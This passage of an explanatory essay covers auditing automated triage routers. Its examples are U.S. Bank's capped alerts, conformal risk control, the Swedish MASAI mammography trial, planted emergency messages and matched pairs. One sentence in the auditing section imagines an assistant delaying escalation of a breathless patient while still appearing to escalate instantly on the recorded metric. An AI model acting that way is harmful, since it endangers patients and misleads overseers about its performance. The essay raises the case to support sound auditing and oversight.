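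U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, ran a good test of this kind and ignored the results. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, describes how the bank capped the number of alerts its software could produce. In November 2011 the bank's staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed from below the alert thresholds had led to a report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps until 2014. When it later reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million.

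Under the threshold rule, a bank that declines to review transactions with a 50% chance of being reportable treats a missed report as at most twice as bad as a review. Probably nobody at the bank chose that ratio. It followed from the caps, which the bank kept so that it could employ fewer investigators. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), accounts with high risk scores produced no alert only because other accounts scored even higher. An organisation can reasonably raise a threshold temporarily when reviewers are busy, but if half the cases just below the threshold need action, it should hire more reviewers.

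Below-the-line tests are good at showing that a threshold is too high, but they can't show that it is low enough, because they examine only a narrow band of scores below it. In the clinic's weighted sample, a test of the 5,000 highest-scored messages below the threshold would have given an estimate of 40 misses and left out the other 100.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

*Conformal risk control* uses labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate within a chosen limit. Suppose the clinic has collected 99 critical messages and wants to miss no more than 5% of future ones. The detector scores all 99, and the clinic sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, so four messages fall below it. The 99 scores divide the scale into 100 gaps. If the next critical message comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any gap. Five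 gaps are below the threshold, so the chance of missing the message is 5%.

In general, with *n* critical messages, the threshold has to satisfy

(number missed + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ceiling.

The method doesn't require calibrated scores or any assumption about their distribution. It can also handle misses of different sizes, as long as there is a largest possible loss and lowering the threshold never increases the loss. But the "+ 1" means that a small set of messages can't support a strict ceiling:

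| Ceiling on the expected miss rate | Fewest critical messages needed | Random messages to read at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | About 9,000 |
| 5% | 19 | About 19,000 |
| 1% | 99 | About 99,000 |

The ceiling applies to the average miss rate over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of the messages, so a particular clinic's miss rate may exceed it. With 99 messages and a 5% ceiling, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that the threshold misses more than 9% of critical messages. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, and a weak detector may have to escalate almost everything to meet the ceiling.

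Selective labels break the guarantee most easily. Suppose the old router missed 20% of critical messages, and the clinic sets its new threshold using only the ones the old router caught. The new threshold will miss about 5% of messages like those. If it also misses the kinds the old router missed, the real rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%, but the clinic will still calculate 5%.

A change in the patients, such as the heart patients in the earlier example, also invalidates it. An average miss rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. If a tenth of critical messages come from older patients and the router misses 32% of those but only 2% of the others, the overall miss rate is 5%.

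The guarantee covers only the router's decisions, not how the nurse responds to them. The method's main condition is that lowering the threshold never increases the final loss. Alarm fatigue can break that condition, as in the earlier example, where the clinic caught fewer critical messages after it lowered the threshold.

### Following up every patient: the Swedish mammography trial

The most convincing way to audit a router is to find out what happened to everyone, including the people it judged to be safe. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this. The trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women who came for breast screening in 2021 and 2022 to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in Europe. In the other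 group, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

The researchers then counted the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

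| | AI score decides how many radiologists read | Two radiologists read every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and an earlier analysis found that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so they could conclude that AI-supported reading was no worse by that standard. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the upper end of the interval at 0.28 more interval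 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 15 more in a group of this size.

Interval cancers matter most for an audit because they include cancers that develop within two years in women whom the AI scored as low-risk and one radiologist then cleared. Sensitivity is less informative about these women. It is the share of all recorded cancers found at screening, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many are diagnosed later. With 338 cancers found at screening and the control group's 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

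According to ecancer, estimates suggest that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous scan. Many of the others were invisible or did not yet exist, so they are more like tasks whose stakes emerge later. Random assignment accounts for these cancers because both groups should have about the same number of them.

The figure also covers more than the low scores. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of earlier scans, 122 of 305 interval cancers had an AI score of 10, and the other 60% scored lower. If the Swedish pattern was similar, more than half of the interval cancers were in the group that one radiologist read, and two radiologists read the rest. The trial doesn't separate the effect of dropping the second reader from the effect of the AI's markings, which may have compensated for the loss of that reader. A hospital that copied the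 routing without the markings could not rely on these results.

Few fields could run an audit like this. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms and is then diagnosed, so the trial could link the diagnosis to the earlier scan. But nobody may ever find a relevant document left in the null set or a laundered payment. The clinic falls in between, because it would have to get hospital records and match them to its own messages.

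The other obstacle is sample size. Suppose a clinic wanted to test whether a new router reduces missed emergencies from 2 to 1 per 10,000 messages. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 235,000 messages in each group, which is feasible for a national health service but not for a single clinic. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England has begun a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

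A smaller trial can work if it concentrates on the people most likely to have been missed. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of 1,315 women whose mammograms had looked clear but whom an AI system rated as high-risk. Only some had an MRI scan. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without the MRI had a cancer that was found late, meaning between screenings or after it had grown or spread, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 women with it. If the two groups were similar in size, these rates amount to only about 20 women across both. The trial resembles a below-the-line test in which the second look also helps the patient, and it has the same limit, because it leaves out women with low AI scores.

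### Planted messages and matched pairs

Emergencies are rare, so an auditor who can't wait for real ones can invent patients and send emergency messages from them through the ordinary channel. The auditor records whether the router escalates each message, how long the nurse takes to open it and what the nurse decides. Because the auditor already knows the correct answer, this tests both the router and the nurse. If the router escalates all 60 invented emergencies, the clinic can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of messages like those.

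Planted messages test only whether the router catches messages like them, which is a serious limitation. An auditor can plant only dangers that someone has thought of, and will probably describe them more clearly than a frightened patient would. The results therefore can't replace a random sample for estimating real misses. They are more useful for comparing versions of a router and for noticing when an update has broken something.

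Planted cases can also test whether the nurse relies too much on the router's label. Sánchez describes experiments in which people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The auditor could label some planted emergencies "probably routine" and see whether the nurse still acts on them. The clinic should tell its nurses that it runs such tests, but not when, and should remove the planted cases before anyone sends an ambulance.

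Matched pairs show which details change the router's decision. The auditor writes two versions of a message that differ in one respect, such as the patient's age, the spelling, or whether the symptom comes before or after the request. These have to be different pairs from the ones used in training. Suppose the auditor writes 200 emergencies, each in standard spelling and again with the mistakes of someone typing in a hurry:

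| | Escalated with mistakes | Not escalated with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated in standard spelling | 170 | 18 |
| Not escalated in standard spelling | 2 | 10 |

The router catches 94% of the well-spelled emergencies and 86% of the misspelled ones. Only the 20 pairs in which it catches one version and misses the other show whether spelling matters, and in 18 of them it catches the well-spelled version. If spelling made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur by chance about 4 times in 10,000. Pairs can also test for the opposite fault, in which a router gives the same score to similarly worded messages with different stakes, such as one about a tight chest and one about a tight schedule.

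### What an auditor should ask for

The auditor needs the full text of every task, including those that were not escalated, along with the router's score, the threshold at the time and the model version. The auditor can use the scores to weight the sample and to count how many more messages the nurse would have received at a lower threshold. Since the EU AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, a clinic may have to require these records in its contract with the supplier.

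The auditor should also ask for estimates of misses by group, such as by age, language and the channel patients used. An ordinary random sample gives poor estimates for these groups. If patients over 80 send 10,000 of the 100,000 unescalated messages, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 of theirs. Even if none of those 100 is critical, the upper limit for this group alone is about 300 misses, the same as the limit for all patients together. The clinic has to sample extra messages from any group it is worried about.

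The auditor should measure time to escalation from the patient's first sign of danger until a person opens the message. If the measurement starts only when the router raises an alert, an assistant can chat with a breathless patient for an hour beforehand and still appear to escalate instantly. The auditor should also check the slowest cases, because the typical wait can be six minutes even when one message in twenty waits until the next morning.

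Records of what reviewers did with escalated tasks show whether escalation leads to any help. For each task, the auditor needs to know who opened it, how long they spent on it and what they did next. If the nurse used to phone a tenth of escalated patients and now phones a fiftieth, the router may be raising more false alarms or the nurse may have stopped reading carefully. Rereading some of the dismissed messages would show which.

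Finally, the auditor should find out who may change the threshold and who has changed it. Under *Transaction Monitoring Methods*, guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, financial firms should limit access to their monitoring systems and require a compliance officer or senior manager to approve changes. They should also test before and after each change, keep written records of the thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and obtain independent validation.

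The clinic should have someone who is not responsible for the nurse's workload approve any rise in the threshold. Approval from a senior person is not enough if that person benefits from a short queue. FinCEN found that U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer removed references to the alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive, and that the employee who managed the monitoring software also prepared its validation. The auditor should also ask which tests the clinic has stopped running and what those tests had found.
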